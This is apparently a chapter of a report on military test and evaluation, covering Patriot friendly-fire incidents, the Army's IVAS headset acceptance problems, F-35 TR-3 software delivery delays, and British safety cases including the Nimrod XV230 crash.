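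Crew review catches fewer of the software's errors when the same fault misleads both. Suppose the software misclassifies one friendly aircraft in 1,000 and crews miss one misclassification in ten. If the two errors are independent, the system wrongly engages one friendly aircraft in 10,000. But if a dead transponder causes most of the software's errors and also misleads the crew, crews may miss nearly all of them, which would keep the rate close to one in 1,000.

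Testing the crew takes far fewer trials than testing the rare event as a whole. Testers could insert wrong classifications into a simulated air battle without warning and count how often the crew holds fire in the time it would have in combat. Catching 29 errors in a row would demonstrate a catch rate of at least 90%, at 95% confidence, for the kinds of error tested. The simulation would also need to include correctly classified missiles, since a crew that never fired would catch every error.

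The British board, the Defense Science Board and Hawley agreed that the Army had trained crews to trust the system. Hawley went further, calling the shootdowns "incidents waiting to happen". He based this judgement on his wider research into automation as well as on the inquiries. He doubted that training alone could solve the problem, because people are bad at monitoring a machine that almost never requires them to intervene. The general who commissioned his study described the job as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". Hawley also complained that the military had never clearly defined its requirement for "positive human control", and that officials considered it met if there was a "warm body" at the controls.

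### Changes after 2003

After the F/A-18 shootdown, the Air Force stopped Patriot units from firing without its specific authorisation, even in self-defence. That protected aircraft, but ballistic missiles often leave too little time to get authorisation. Hawley thought the order effectively took Patriot out of the war, though luckily there were no more missiles to intercept. The Army later added oversight of firing decisions, included incidents like those of 2003 in training and taught crews to question the software's classifications, but it did not substantially lengthen the training. The head of RAF Strike Command recommended checking every aircraft's IFF after take-off and changing the Tornado's cockpit warning to show every kind of IFF failure.

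The Army also wrote new software to fix many of the problems from Iraq and tested it in 2006. Hawley, whose team took part, reported that friendly-fire shootdowns and the conditions behind them were still "all-too-frequent". Testers rewrote events because the crews had not trained enough, and the changes made the results harder to interpret. DOT&E noted that the Army still had only one simulator, which ruled out a robust evaluation of a whole battalion.

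Hawley's team came under heavy pressure to support a conditional release of the software, with fixes to follow. Army rules required the programme manager to submit a "get well" plan for equipment faults, and the independent evaluator monitored its progress. The evaluator decided he had no authority to demand a similar plan from the commands responsible for training. A software fault could therefore hold up the release, but a crew's inability to catch it led only to advice to another command.

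The Army tried to verify better classification software in a flight test in December 2007, but both targets failed. By then the Army was acquiring a second simulator. In January 2017, Hawley wrote that crews in tests of software upgrades still had incidents like those of 2003, particularly when events did not follow the script. A later version of Patriot finished its initial operational test in November 2017, and DOT&E issued its findings in a classified report in April 2018.

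## The Army's augmented-reality headset: user acceptance without a threshold

The Army put soldiers' opinions at the centre of its programme to develop an augmented-reality headset for the infantry, whereas its testers had often treated Patriot crews' questionnaire answers as a side issue. The Army surveyed soldiers in one test after another but never decided how favourable their answers had to be. It bought nearly 10,000 headsets, which are now in storage.

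The Integrated Visual Augmentation System (IVAS) displayed maps, route markers and other tactical information on see-through goggles. Microsoft based it on its commercial HoloLens headset. The goggles had low-light and thermal cameras for night fighting, and could show the view through the rifle's sight over a wireless link. Squads could also rehearse against virtual enemies. Each soldier carried a small computer, a radio and three batteries to run the system.

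The Army planned to buy 121,500 sets. The contract allowed it to spend up to about $22 billion over ten years, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Army’s Integrated Visual Augmentation System (IVAS)/Soldier Borne Mission Command (SBMC)* (2026).

### Soldiers' opinions as the requirement

At a conference in 2019, Brigadier General Anthony Potts, who led the modernisation of infantry gear, said the Army's "number one factor" in evaluating the headset was "Do soldiers love it?" He conceded that this was "soft and squishy". Breaking Defense's *Soldiers, Coders Surprise Army Brass By Changing IVAS Goggles* (2019) reported that the programme had no rigid requirements, only repeated cycles of field tests, feedback and fixes.

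The approach had advantages. The Army had wanted soldiers to be able to identify a target 900 metres away at night, which required large lenses. Soldiers told the developers that they cared more about peripheral vision, so the next version had a shorter range of 300 metres and a field of view of 80 degrees instead of 40. Negotiating that change under a fixed requirement might have taken months. In a statement quoted in Space War's *Soldier involvement driving development of IVAS headset system*, the Army promised that the method would eliminate the "historical probability of fielding a system Soldiers reject".

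The Army called its main trials "Soldier Touch Points". In the first, in spring 2019, small teams of soldiers and Marines navigated, fired airsoft rifles and looked for targets in low light. According to DOT&E, the operational test office, testers held focus groups, surveyed participants about acceptance and recorded whether they completed each task.

The second trial ran for almost four weeks that autumn and included platoon missions with 49 troops. The surveys covered overall acceptance, satisfaction and how much the headset helped with each activity. A report published on DVIDS, the military's media service, called the feedback "largely positive", but DOT&E found that it varied by unit. Soldiers from the 82nd Airborne Division and Marines were generally favourable, but Rangers and Special Forces did not think most of the headset's functions improved on their existing equipment. Troops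 also gave the headset low scores for shooting and land navigation.

A company-sized unit tried the first ruggedised version in October 2020. DOT&E kept the findings on comfort and acceptance out of its public report to comply with the programme's classification guide. That December, the Pentagon's acquisition chief authorised the Army to buy up to 10,000 of the next version, provided the Army fixed the known problems and verified the fixes before fielding.

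### The April 2022 audit

The DoD Office of Inspector General's *Audit of the Army's Integrated Visual Augmentation System* (2022) concentrated on the programme's fourth trial, in April 2021. The auditors selected 56 survey questions about communications, lethality, mobility, protection, situational awareness and survivability. Soldiers answered, for example, whether they were satisfied with the headset and would recommend it. The Pentagon removed the answers and the number of participants from the public version, but the auditors described the results as both positive and negative.

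The auditors' main finding was that the Army had no percentage or other measure for deciding whether those answers were good enough. Officials also did not agree on what acceptance meant. The auditors defined it as users' attitude to the system, including how useful and easy to use they found it. Army Futures Command took it to mean "a Soldier doing their job better and quicker", which describes performance. The deputy programme manager said that the headset's product description contained the acceptance requirements, but the auditors found no measure of acceptance in it.

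The auditors warned that buying the headset without user acceptance "could result in wasting up to $21.88 billion in taxpayer funds". The Army called this "inflammatory", according to FedScoop's *Army’s futuristic IVAS headset could be a waste of $22B*. It pointed out that the figure was a ten-year contract ceiling that included possible sales to other services and foreign governments. The Army was right that $21.88 billion was not a forecast. *Weapon Systems Acquisition* (2026), by the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal spending for Congress, estimates that the Army actually spent about $1.8 billion, a twelfth of the ceiling.

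The Army's more serious objection, as the auditors paraphrased it, was that acceptance "is not a metric that lends itself to objective measures". Fatigue, weather and familiarity with older equipment affect soldiers' answers. Soldiers had also been slow to accept night-vision goggles, machine guns and motor transport in place of horses. The Assistant Secretary of the Army for acquisition added that the Army used soldier feedback to make design trade-offs, not production decisions. This claim is hard to reconcile with Potts's "number one factor", or with the programme's stated goal of tying its success directly to user acceptance.

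The auditors asked the Army to define acceptance levels for the headset and to verify before production that the programme had met them. The Assistant Secretary agreed to the verification but offered only to "explain" the measures, so he would have no defined level to check the results against.

### The 2022 operational test

An infantry company tested version 1.0 of the headset at Fort Bragg, North Carolina, in May and June 2022. The company carried out two 72-hour missions with the headset and one with its current equipment. Soldiers also used both on three live-fire ranges, by day and night. Testers could therefore compare the headset directly with the goggles it was meant to replace, which a satisfaction survey alone would not have allowed.

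The company accomplished its missions more successfully with its current equipment than with the headset, according to DOT&E's *Integrated Visual Augmentation System (IVAS)*. On the range where soldiers manoeuvred in pairs, they hit fewer targets with the headset and engaged them more slowly. Most soldiers reported at least one physical symptom, such as headache, eyestrain, nausea or neck strain. DOT&E wrote that acceptance "remains low", and soldiers preferred their current equipment.

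In a trial that March, the headset met its requirement for the average time between failures that disabled the whole system. It did worse in the summer, although DOT&E described the longer trend as improving. The time between failures of essential functions had not improved across three versions. A soldier who loses one essential function at night may have little use for a headset that is otherwise working, so the whole-system figure could improve without making soldiers more satisfied.

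In the restricted version of the test report, leaders and soldiers said that the headset "enhanced navigation and coordination of unit movements", according to a Bloomberg report in Stars and Stripes (2022). The Director of the operational test office recommended that the Army improve the headset before deploying it widely, rather than abandon it.

DOT&E never gave a formal verdict on version 1.0. Its 2023 report said it could not determine whether the headset was effective or suitable because the version tested was not representative of production. After the test, the Army still planned to field 5,000 sets of version 1.0 with better reliability and 5,000 of version 1.1 with a better low-light sensor. Congress had frozen $350 million of procurement money until the programme completed its operational test and briefed the appropriations committees, but the programme could meet that condition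 even with a bad result, as it could under the law on full production.

### Willingness, satisfaction and performance

Soldiers can be satisfied with a device and still choose another one. The Rangers and Special Forces liked the headset's text translation and its ability to identify persons of interest. But they already had good night-vision and navigation equipment, so their willingness to use the headset depended on what they would have to give up. Soldiers may also wear a headset because their commander ordered it, which does not show that they have accepted it.

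Technical improvements may also not make users more satisfied. Microsoft worked on the quality of the display before the March 2022 trial, but the improvement varied between headsets, and soldiers were no more satisfied with the sensors or with their ability to detect the enemy. In 2019, by contrast, soldiers loved training against virtual enemies even though Potts's team had expected complaints about the crude graphics.

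The Army's examples of night-vision goggles and machine guns show that soldiers may dislike equipment that would help them fight. But that defence requires evidence that the equipment improves performance, and in 2022 the infantry company both disliked the headset and performed worse with it.

Good performance would not have been enough either. If the headset let each wearer hit 20% more targets but only half the soldiers kept it on, the company's hits would rise by only about 10%. The Army should have set separate thresholds for use and performance and required the headset to meet both. Testers who measure pilots' trust in autonomous aircraft face a similar problem.

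### What a usable threshold needs

"Soldiers shall accept the headset" leaves out the population, the task, the behaviour or question, the minimum score and the consequence of missing it. A version with those details might read:

*After a 72-hour mission including night operations, at least 70% of infantry soldiers trained on both devices shall choose the headset over their current goggles for the next night mission, demonstrated at 80% confidence. If they do not, the Army shall buy no more headsets until a new version passes.*

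The mix of soldiers surveyed could decide whether the headset passes. Suppose that 80% of conventional infantry would choose the headset but only 30% of Rangers would. With nine conventional infantry soldiers for every Ranger, 75% of the sample would choose the headset and it would pass, but with equal numbers of each, only 55% would choose it and it would fail. The Army could avoid this by setting a separate threshold for each kind of unit, or by buying the headset only for units that want it.

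Naming the task prevents a good score for daytime map reading from offsetting poor vision at night. Observing a free choice also has an advantage over asking soldiers whether they are satisfied, because choosing makes them compare the headset's benefits with its weight and discomfort. If the Army used a survey instead, it would have to decide in advance how to treat neutral answers. If 45% of answers were positive, 25% neutral and 30% negative, the approval rate would be 45% with neutral answers included and 60% without them.

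The pass mark also has to allow for luck. If exactly 70% of all infantry soldiers would choose the headset, a random sample of 100 has about a 16% chance of including 75 or more who would, and about a 22% chance of including 74 or more. Since 80% confidence allows at most a 20% chance of passing by luck, the pass mark is 75 out of 100.

Like the truck's trips, soldiers' choices may not be independent, because members of a squad share missions and complaints. Statisticians can correct for this by dividing the number of soldiers by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the squad size and ρ measures the similarity of choices within a squad. For squads of nine and a ρ of 0.2, the divisor is 2.6. The 100 soldiers then provide as much information as 38 independent ones, and the pass mark rises to about 79%.

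A count of soldiers' choices is as objective as a count of hits on a range, even though their preferences are subjective. Testing both devices on similar missions would also reduce the effects of fatigue and weather. Familiarity is harder to deal with because soldiers may have used the old goggles for years. The Army would have to give them enough training on the headset first. The Army also objected that a universal measure would hamper individual programmes, but the auditors had asked only for a policy that required each programme to set its own.

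### Was repeated feedback enough?

The Army's best defence was that it did not need a pass mark, because continual feedback would show developers what to fix. According to the U.S. Army's *Third IVAS evaluation slated for July*, Potts said the Army had gathered more than 2,000 hours of feedback in the first few months. Anduril, the defence company that later took over the contract, put the programme's total at 260,000 hours of soldier input.

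Some of it changed decisions. After disappointing results in 2021, the Army delayed the operational test by about eight months to fix problems. But three of the main complaints lasted through most of the programme:

| Complaint | Prototype, 2019 | Version 1.0, 2022 | Version 1.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low-light vision | Poor sensors prevented some night navigation | Soldiers cited poor low-light performance | GAO found the problem not adequately fixed |
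| Field of view | Soldiers asked for more peripheral vision | Soldiers cited limited peripheral vision | Redesign reduced the view from 70 to 60 degrees |
| Comfort | Discomfort during long use | Most soldiers reported physical symptoms | GAO found that added helmet weight remained a problem |

The available technology may not have been able to solve some of these problems, since a wider view or a better sensor can add weight. Feedback could reveal that conflict but gave the Army no rule for when to stop buying. If the purchase had depended on a minimum level of user acceptance, the Army might have stopped it in 2022, when the company's soldiers preferred their old equipment.

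Testing became more limited after that. The Army never operationally tested version 1.1, according to GAO findings quoted in *US Army will mothball 10,000 sets of clunky IVAS goggles, report reveals* (Seck, 2026). For the redesigned version 1.2, senior leaders ordered a user assessment with two infantry squads in August 2024. DOT&E observed parts of it but did not count it as an operational test. With the same correction for squads, 18 soldiers would provide about as much information on acceptance as seven independent ones.

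### A new contractor and a new programme

The Army transferred the contract from Microsoft to Anduril in April 2025. It also cancelled that month's operational assessment of version 1.2 and decided not to test, produce or field any more versions, according to DOT&E.

The Army and GAO disagreed about whether the redesign had worked. An Army spokesperson told Task & Purpose (*The Army bought 10,000 IVAS headsets. Soldiers won't use them*) that version 1.2 had improved the low-light sensors and reliability "sufficiently" but cost too much to produce at scale. GAO concluded that the programme had not adequately resolved users' complaints and had ended with a product they found less useful than their old equipment. The cancelled assessment could have provided better evidence about who was right.

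The Army also said that it decided against fielding the first 10,000 headsets because of soldiers' feedback, but it had already bought them. In this limited sense, the Army kept its promise not to field a system that soldiers rejected. GAO's *Weapon Systems Annual Assessment* reports that the Army cannot reuse components from versions 1.0 and 1.1 in the successor because the design was not modular.

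The Army awarded Anduril $159 million and Rivet, a start-up, $195 million to develop competing prototypes of the headset's successor, Soldier Borne Mission Command. Anduril's headset resembles the original, while Rivet has built smart glasses. *Startup wants US soldiers to command AI agents through its smart glasses* (Terrill, 2026) reports that Rivet had delivered its first 70 prototypes by October 2026.

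The Army plans continuous operational assessments with feedback from its brigades. GAO welcomed this as a way to improve each version. However, the Congressional Research Service still listed user acceptance as an open issue in July 2026 and suggested that Congress could require assessments of it. The House Armed Services Committee has proposed asking GAO to review the programme, according to Defense Daily's *HASC Wants Closer Look At Army’s SBMC Program*.

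Rivet's chief executive wants soldiers to use the glasses to command AI agents, which would command robots and drones. Testers would then need to measure how often the agents carry out soldiers' orders correctly, as well as whether soldiers like wearing the glasses.

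## The F-35: late tests and deliveries with incomplete software

When soldiers rejected the augmented-reality headset, the Army could put it in storage and keep using its old goggles, but the Pentagon could not set aside the F-35 fighter so easily. By the time the operational test office reported its conclusions in February 2024, US forces already had more than 600 F-35s, and the factory had switched to building an upgraded version that nobody had operationally tested.

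Lockheed Martin builds the F-35A for the Air Force, the F-35B, which can land vertically, for the Marine Corps, and the F-35C for Navy aircraft carriers. The United States plans to buy 2,470. GAO's *F-35 Joint Strike Fighter* (2024) puts the cost of developing, buying and operating them at more than $2 trillion. A joint programme office manages the work for the three services and for foreign buyers.

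### The wait for a simulator

The Pentagon originally hoped to approve full-rate production in December 2019, according to Navy Times' *DOD delays key F-35 tests, lowering chance of 2023 production decision* (2023). Testers began with cold-weather trials in January 2018 and started the formal operational test that December. By June 2021 they had finished 89 mission trials over open ranges and 75 live weapon events. The remaining 64 trials needed a simulator that was not ready.

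Testers needed a simulator because the two sides cannot fire missiles at each other on a range, and the Pentagon lacked the modern air defences to reproduce what an F-35 might face in a war. In the Joint Simulation Environment, in Maryland, F-35 pilots sit in realistic cockpits under domed screens while other pilots fly the enemy aircraft. Computers model the missiles and ground defences, and the simulated F-35s run the real aircraft's mission software. Engineers had to validate the simulator before testers could rely on it. If the model made an enemy radar too weak, for example, the F-35 could win simulated fights that it would lose in combat.

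Technical problems and the pandemic delayed the simulator (Breaking Defense, 2023). The programme's executive committee accredited it, "with limitations", on 1 September 2023. It still fell short of its requirements in 65 ways, according to *F-35 Joint Strike Fighter (JSF)*, that year's report by the operational test office (DOT&E). The office reviewed the plans for dealing with these deficiencies and approved the trials. The test team completed all 64 trials by 21 September. The F-35s attacked targets protected by fighters and ground defences in 31 trials, defended against cruise missiles in 22, and defended against piloted aircraft in 11.

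A redacted version of the final test report, DOT&E (2024), describes several limits on this evidence. The simulator ran the software that F-35s had used at the start of the formal test, almost five years earlier. The office accepted this because later versions had added very little capability. Simulated aircraft also never broke down, whereas 13 of 20 trials in the matching open-air missions went ahead without the planned formations of four aircraft of the same version because too few were working. Although a third of the simulator trials were about cruise missile defence, the limitations "effectively precluded" an assessment of that whole mission, both in the simulator and on the range.

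Testers also flew fewer open-air trials than planned. They completed 10 of 16 against piloted aircraft. The plan called for 24 valid trials of attack missions, but after five months the operational test office agreed to 20, with fewer against missile systems the F-35 could jam. This was probably a sensible use of scarce flights, since it kept the trials against systems the aircraft could not jam.

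### The verdict and the production decision

In *Statement by Dr. Douglas C. Schmidt* (2024), the Director of the operational test office told Congress that the testing was adequate to evaluate the F-35 "in the operational scenarios and conditions directed" by the test plans. That wording limits the claim to those scenarios and conditions. He did not say publicly whether the aircraft was effective, and the report's overall conclusions are redacted.

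The programme's head was more forthcoming at the same hearing. In *Statement of Lieutenant General Michael Schmidt* (2024), he said that the F-35 "performs very well against the threat for which it was designed", but the threat was still evolving. He may have summarised the classified findings fairly, but he was the official responsible for delivering the aircraft.

More information is public about the F-35's suitability. The aircraft missed all but one of its requirements for availability, reliability and maintainability, according to *F-35 Testing Report Reveals Problems with Production Decisions* by the Project On Government Oversight (POGO), the watchdog group that obtained the redacted report. On every F-35A flight in the test, the aircraft fell short of its stealth standard. The report also found that the F-35's gun could not hit its targets because of faults in its design and installation.

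The Pentagon approved full-rate production on 12 March 2024, about a month after the report. The law sets no minimum interval between the two. POGO says that staff of some members of the armed services committees had still not seen any version of the report by October. The operational test office had briefed one House subcommittee in March, so Congress received the findings, but few people there could study or openly discuss them. POGO wants Congress to require a waiting period and unclassified conclusions.

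The decision had little effect on production. The programme had formally been in low-rate production until then, but GAO found that the company had been building at or near the full rate for several years. It delivered 501 aircraft from 2020 to 2023, after the date when the Pentagon had first hoped to make the decision. An unfavourable decision could still have stopped later purchases, but the services would have had to repair, restrict or retire hundreds of aircraft they already owned.

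### Deliveries stop and resume

By then, the factory was building aircraft with Technology Refresh 3 (TR-3), a $1.9 billion upgrade with a new central processor, more memory and a new cockpit display. The F-35 needs TR-3 for much of Block 4, a wider programme of new weapons, sensors and electronic warfare functions. TR-3 first flew in January 2023, and the programme planned to deliver aircraft with it from July. By the end of September, engineers had completed 32 of the 205 planned development flights, according to DOT&E.

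The government would accept the new aircraft only with the TR-3 hardware and software "installed and stable", in GAO's words. The first software release was supposed to reproduce functions that older F-35s already had. But some test pilots had to restart their radar and electronic warfare systems in flight, and in some conditions the new processor did not start. The services stopped accepting aircraft in July 2023.

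Lockheed Martin kept building aircraft at the contracted rate and parked them at its facilities. Processors were so scarce that the company used eight sets of TR-3 hardware to move aircraft through assembly, removing each set before the aircraft was complete.

In July 2024 the services agreed to accept aircraft with a "truncated" version of the software. According to DOT&E's *F-35 Joint Strike Fighter (JSF)* for 2024, engineers had made this version more stable by disabling combat functions already in use on older F-35s.

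| | Original terms | Interim terms |
|---|---|---|
| First deliveries | July 2023 | July 2024 |
| Software | Stable, with the functions of older F-35s | Stable enough to fly, with some combat functions disabled |
| Use | Combat and training | Training |
| Money | Extra fees for delivering on time | About $5 million withheld per aircraft |

GAO's *F-35 Joint Strike Fighter* (2025) reports that Lockheed Martin would receive parts of the withheld money as it met certain conditions, such as showing that the weapons worked or completing the processor. By May 2025 the programme had accepted 174 aircraft on these terms, including all those parked because of TR-3. The government would have withheld up to $870 million in total, at $5 million per aircraft. That $5 million is only about 3% of the programme's average procurement estimate of about $159 million per planned aircraft.

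Pilots could use the new aircraft to learn to fly the F-35, and mechanics could practise maintaining the new equipment. But the services could not send the aircraft on the combat missions they were bought for. When deliveries resumed, DOT&E added that the extent of the limits on the aircraft's combat capability was "not known".

Michael Schmidt had told Congress that a second software release would bring full combat capability. By the end of September 2025, the programme office had designated both the first and second releases unsuitable for operational testing. The services had received 158 upgraded aircraft, none capable of combat, according to DOT&E's *F-35 Lightning II*, published in March 2026. (GAO's higher figure for May probably includes aircraft for foreign buyers.) The first dedicated operational test of TR-3 was expected to use the third release. Lockheed Martin planned to start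 delivering combat-capable TR-3 aircraft in 2026, three years late.

The missing software has also affected readiness. GAO's *Actions Needed to Ensure Updated Strategy Improves Persistent Readiness Challenges* (2026) reported that the share of time F-35s could perform all their missions fell from 38% in fiscal year 2021 to 25% in 2025. Air Force officials attributed the latest drop partly to new aircraft waiting for software, and also to scarce parts and corrosion, according to Marine Corps Times' *Only 1 in 4 F-35s is fully mission capable, GAO finds* (2026). Software cannot explain most of the shortfall, because the 158 upgraded aircraft made up 19% of the US fleet in September 2025, and excluding them would raise the rate to only about 31%.

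### What "stable" left open

Schmidt said the software had to be "stable, capable, and maintainable" for the interim release. The programme's international steering board had approved acceptance criteria for that release, but he gave Congress no figures. A testable version of "stable" might require an average of at least 20 flight hours between restarts of a combat system, demonstrated at 80% confidence. Testers would need about 32 flight hours with no restarts, or about 60 with one, by the method used for the minehunting vehicle.

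They would also need a reliable count of restarts. The F-35's maintenance system does not log them automatically, and DOT&E found that pilots seldom reported them. Only the contractor's engineers had software tools that could identify them. As a result, the fleet's official reliability figures leave out software instability. A squadron checking whether its new aircraft met such a threshold would have to rely on the contractor, which was also responsible for meeting it.

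### Why the services took the aircraft

The programme had good reasons to accept aircraft that could not be used in combat. New pilots need aircraft to fly, and new squadrons have to train before they can deploy. Schmidt also argued that stopping work on the first release would free engineers, laboratories and test aircraft for the second, which mattered more for combat.

GAO also warned that Lockheed Martin would run out of space to park aircraft if the software was delayed past April 2024. The company was responsible for guarding and maintaining the parked aircraft, but the government would bear much of the cost if a storm or fire damaged them. Programme officials told GAO that leaving potentially more than 100 aircraft parked was too risky.

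The backlog would also take a long time to clear. Officials thought they could certify about 20 aircraft a month, up from the usual 13, but the factory was meant to produce about 13 new ones a month. A backlog of 100 would therefore shrink by only about seven a month and take about 14 months to clear.

The operational test office objected mainly to the lack of a plan for testing the upgraded aircraft before units received them. The programme had not arranged in time for the modified aircraft, recording instruments and stable software that the test squadrons needed. In 2024 the test office expected dedicated testing to begin about two years after deliveries. The programme office responded that one of the test office's annual reports "highlights shortcomings without adequately addressing the corrective actions", according to Defense Daily's *F-35 Program Says It Has ‘Eliminated’ More Than 20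 ‘Readiness Degraders’*.

The two positions are compatible. An aircraft without working weapons can be useful for training, and a training squadron does not need proof that its aircraft would survive in combat. But the services also intended these aircraft for combat. They were relying on later software to make them capable of it, although no operational test had yet shown that it would.

### Four ways to proceed without a pass

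The F-35 programme used at least four ways to move forward when the system had not met its original terms.

| What the buyer does | F-35 example | What remains unsettled |
|---|---|---|
| Changes the requirement | The programme accepts some defects permanently, for example in return for a lower price | Nothing, because the company no longer has to fix them |
| Defers a capability | Block 4 functions that need a better engine move to a later programme | When the services will get them |
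| Postpones a test | The simulator trials take place in 2023, years later than planned | Whether the aircraft performs as required |
| Accepts conditionally | The services take TR-3 aircraft and withhold some of the money | Whether the company will meet the conditions after delivery |

None of these is a formal waiver, which matters more in the later case of AI models on military networks. The TR-3 deliveries combined a deferred capability, a postponed test and conditional acceptance, but the services still required aircraft that could fight. Block 4 is harder to classify because the programme is postponing some of its functions and dropping others that it says the services no longer need. It expects to finish the smaller package in 2031, five years after it had planned to finish the original 66 capabilities. If officials report Block 4 as complete then, they will mean a different set of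 functions from the one the programme promised in 2018.

The programme had also accepted aircraft conditionally before. When an aircraft does not fully meet its contract, Lockheed Martin submits a "major variance request" asking to deliver it anyway. GAO found such requests in every production lot, with an average of about 40 per aircraft since the tenth lot. In March 2025, 475 of 830 different variances remained open, some after 15 years. The programme said it planned to close them all but had no dates for doing so. Officials described most as low-risk but could not provide supporting data, because the details were scattered across hundreds of documents.

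If a condition has no deadline, the requirement can change in practice without anyone deciding to change it. To prevent this, the buyer needs a single list of all unmet conditions, showing for each one the due date, the money withheld and the official who can cancel the condition.

### Why refusal becomes harder

A buyer who rejects a single prototype after testing loses only the cost of that prototype. By 2024, continuing to refuse TR-3 aircraft would have left more of them parked, increased the government's financial risk and left fewer aircraft for training. Each month of production made these problems worse without improving the software. GAO concluded that the programme's decision to plan for high production rates before TR-3 was ready had contributed to the services' need to accept aircraft that could not fight.

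The services retained some power, since they refused deliveries for a year and then withheld money. But the programme weakened the financial pressure by changing other parts of the contract. Lockheed Martin was going to miss most of its fees for on-time delivery of the aircraft in lots 15 to 17. The programme redirected more than $100 million of those fees to improving the company's software laboratories, and more than $100 million to repairs, TR-3 hardware and test equipment. Redirecting the fees may well have helped to remove the causes of the delay, but it also gave the company a second chance to earn money it would otherwise have lost for being late.

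A stronger contract would link the size of the next order to test results. If the software failed to meet a stated threshold by a certain date, the government would buy fewer aircraft until it passed. When production slows, suppliers lose work and each aircraft may become more expensive. GAO acknowledged that changing the agreed quantities could affect costs, but noted that the company was already missing its planned deliveries. In 2024 the company delivered 110 aircraft, all late, by an average of 238 days. GAO recommended that the Pentagon evaluate how many aircraft the company could deliver on time and reconsider its use of incentive fees.

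### When the software changes after delivery

The operational test report of February 2024 covered aircraft with the older hardware. The production decision a month later allowed the factory to continue at full rate with the new hardware, which had not undergone an operational test. The airframe and engine were largely the same, so much of the earlier evidence still applied. It applied much less to the radar, electronic warfare and other functions that depended on the new processor and software.

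Accepting unfinished software is easier to justify than accepting unfinished hardware, because the supplier can add missing functions later without rebuilding the aircraft. This holds only if the hardware is sound. An independent review team told the F-35 programme that immature hardware was making the TR-3 software harder to integrate, and engineers were using software to work around hardware problems.

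Updates can also break functions that already work. The programme planned three development versions of 30R08, the last software release planned for aircraft with the older hardware, but needed at least 13. During fiscal year 2025, testers wrote 17 deficiency reports on it, six in the most severe category. Many of the reports concerned functions that had worked in earlier releases. DOT&E took this as a sign of inadequate regression testing (repeating old tests after a change). Dedicated operational testing of 30R08 began only in September 2025, nearly four years after its first development flight.

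The simulator will also lag behind. The programme planned to accredit it for 30R08 in early fiscal year 2027, more than a year after flight testing of that version began. The programme had contracted for only one more update of the simulated F-35 after the version matching the third TR-3 release. The operational test office called this "unacceptable" and asked for an update with every release that adds capability.

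Squadrons with older F-35s could keep flying with the previous release while testers found faults in 30R08. The TR-3 aircraft had no earlier operational software to use instead, so buyers could not refuse the new software without also refusing the aircraft.

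## British safety cases: the Nimrod crash and the rules for "dependable" AI

The operational test report on the F-35 covered aircraft with older hardware, so officials had to judge how much of its evidence still applied to the new ones. British military rules require engineers to write down that kind of reasoning in an assurance case, called a safety case when the claim is about safety. Regulations introduced in 2002 required safety cases for military aircraft, and in 2024 the Ministry of Defence (MOD) issued rules that call for similar reasoning about AI. In 2006, a Nimrod reconnaissance aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan after officials had signed off its safety case, and all 14 people on board died.

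### How an assurance case works

An assurance case starts with a top claim about the system, for example that it is safe for a stated use. Engineers divide the top claim into subclaims small enough to check, and attach evidence, such as test results, to each. They also write an argument explaining why the evidence supports the subclaims and why the subclaims together support the top claim. According to *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* (2026), claims and evidence without a sound argument create only "the appearance of assurance".

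A good safety case also records the doubts that could undermine it, which engineers call "defeaters". *Defeater Cards* (2026) proposes a standard way to record and manage them.

Suppose a reconnaissance drone carries software that marks armoured vehicles in its video for an analyst to check. The top claim might be: "By day, over open country and from up to 1,500 metres, the software marks at least 90% of armoured vehicles and wrongly marks no more than 1% of civilian vehicles." A very small case for it could look like this:

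| Subclaim | Evidence | Recorded doubt |
|---|---|---|
| The software meets both thresholds on test images | It marked 940 of 1,000 armoured vehicles and 4 of 1,000 civilian ones | Some test images may also have been in the training data |
| **The test images represent what the drone will see in the field** | The images cover open country by day, at all the stated distances | None of the armoured vehicles is under a camouflage net |
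| The drone runs the software that engineers tested | The version numbers match | The drone's camera may differ from the one that took the test images |

The laboratory results meet both thresholds at 95% confidence. But they describe only the test images, and the subclaim in bold is where engineers extrapolate from them to field use.

Suppose the enemy hides 30% of its armoured vehicles under nets, and the software marks only half of those. It would then mark 0.7 × 94% + 0.3 × 50%, or about 81%, of all the vehicles, well below the threshold. With the same detection rates, the top claim would be true only if the enemy hid no more than about 9% of its vehicles. Testing another 10,000 images without nets would make the 94% figure more precise but would not reduce this problem.

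The engineers could deal with the doubt by filming vehicles under nets. Twenty-nine successes in a row would be enough, as in the test suggested for Patriot crews, provided the engineers varied the conditions. They could also narrow the top claim to vehicles without nets, or ask a named official to accept the risk. For AI agents, the link between test evidence and field use is even weaker.

### The Nimrod safety case

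Royal Air Force Nimrod XV230 caught fire and crashed in Helmand Province on 2 September 2006, after refuelling in the air. The fire was in a part of the fuselage that the crew could not reach and that had no automatic fire suppression. The government asked Charles Haddon-Cave, then a senior barrister, to investigate. In *The Nimrod Review* (2009), he concluded that fuel had most probably overflowed during refuelling and ignited on a hot air duct. He traced the danger to design changes made in about 1969, 1979 and 1989.

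The manufacturer, BAE Systems, wrote the first two phases of the Nimrod's safety case, and the MOD's Nimrod project team completed the third. QinetiQ, a defence technology company, was the independent adviser. The work took nearly four years, ending in March 2005, and cost more than £400,000, according to a passage of the review quoted in the London Review of Books' *Normalisation of Deviance*.

Haddon-Cave called the Nimrod safety case "a lamentable job from start to finish" in the review's executive summary, reprinted as *Haddon Cave Report Into The Loss Of RAF Nimrod Xv230*. He found that those involved widely assumed the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown successfully for 30 years, and this assumption turned the safety case into a paperwork exercise.

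Much of the evidence from thirty years of flying came from different conditions. British Aerospace fitted the permanent refuelling equipment only in about 1989, the RAF began using the aircraft more heavily in the late 1990s, and the aircraft were ageing. Flights from the 1970s therefore showed very little about the risk of refuelling an old Nimrod in the air during a war. The project also had a recent warning when a hot air duct ruptured on another Nimrod in November 2004, four months before the safety case was finished.

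BAE Systems left 40% of the hazards "Open" and 30% "Unclassified". Some were in both groups, including hazard H73, the risk of fire from the duct. Haddon-Cave found that, at handover meetings in 2004, the company deliberately did not disclose how many hazards it had left in this state and gave the impression that it had finished the work. The project team signed the work off, and so did QinetiQ, which had not read any of the company's reports. In a speech to nuclear engineers, *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World* (2017), Haddon-Cave said this had happened "during a PowerPoint session on a warm afternoon".

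The MOD's project team then assessed the remaining hazards itself and rated H73 "Tolerable". Haddon-Cave concluded that careful work on the safety case would have prevented the loss of the aircraft.

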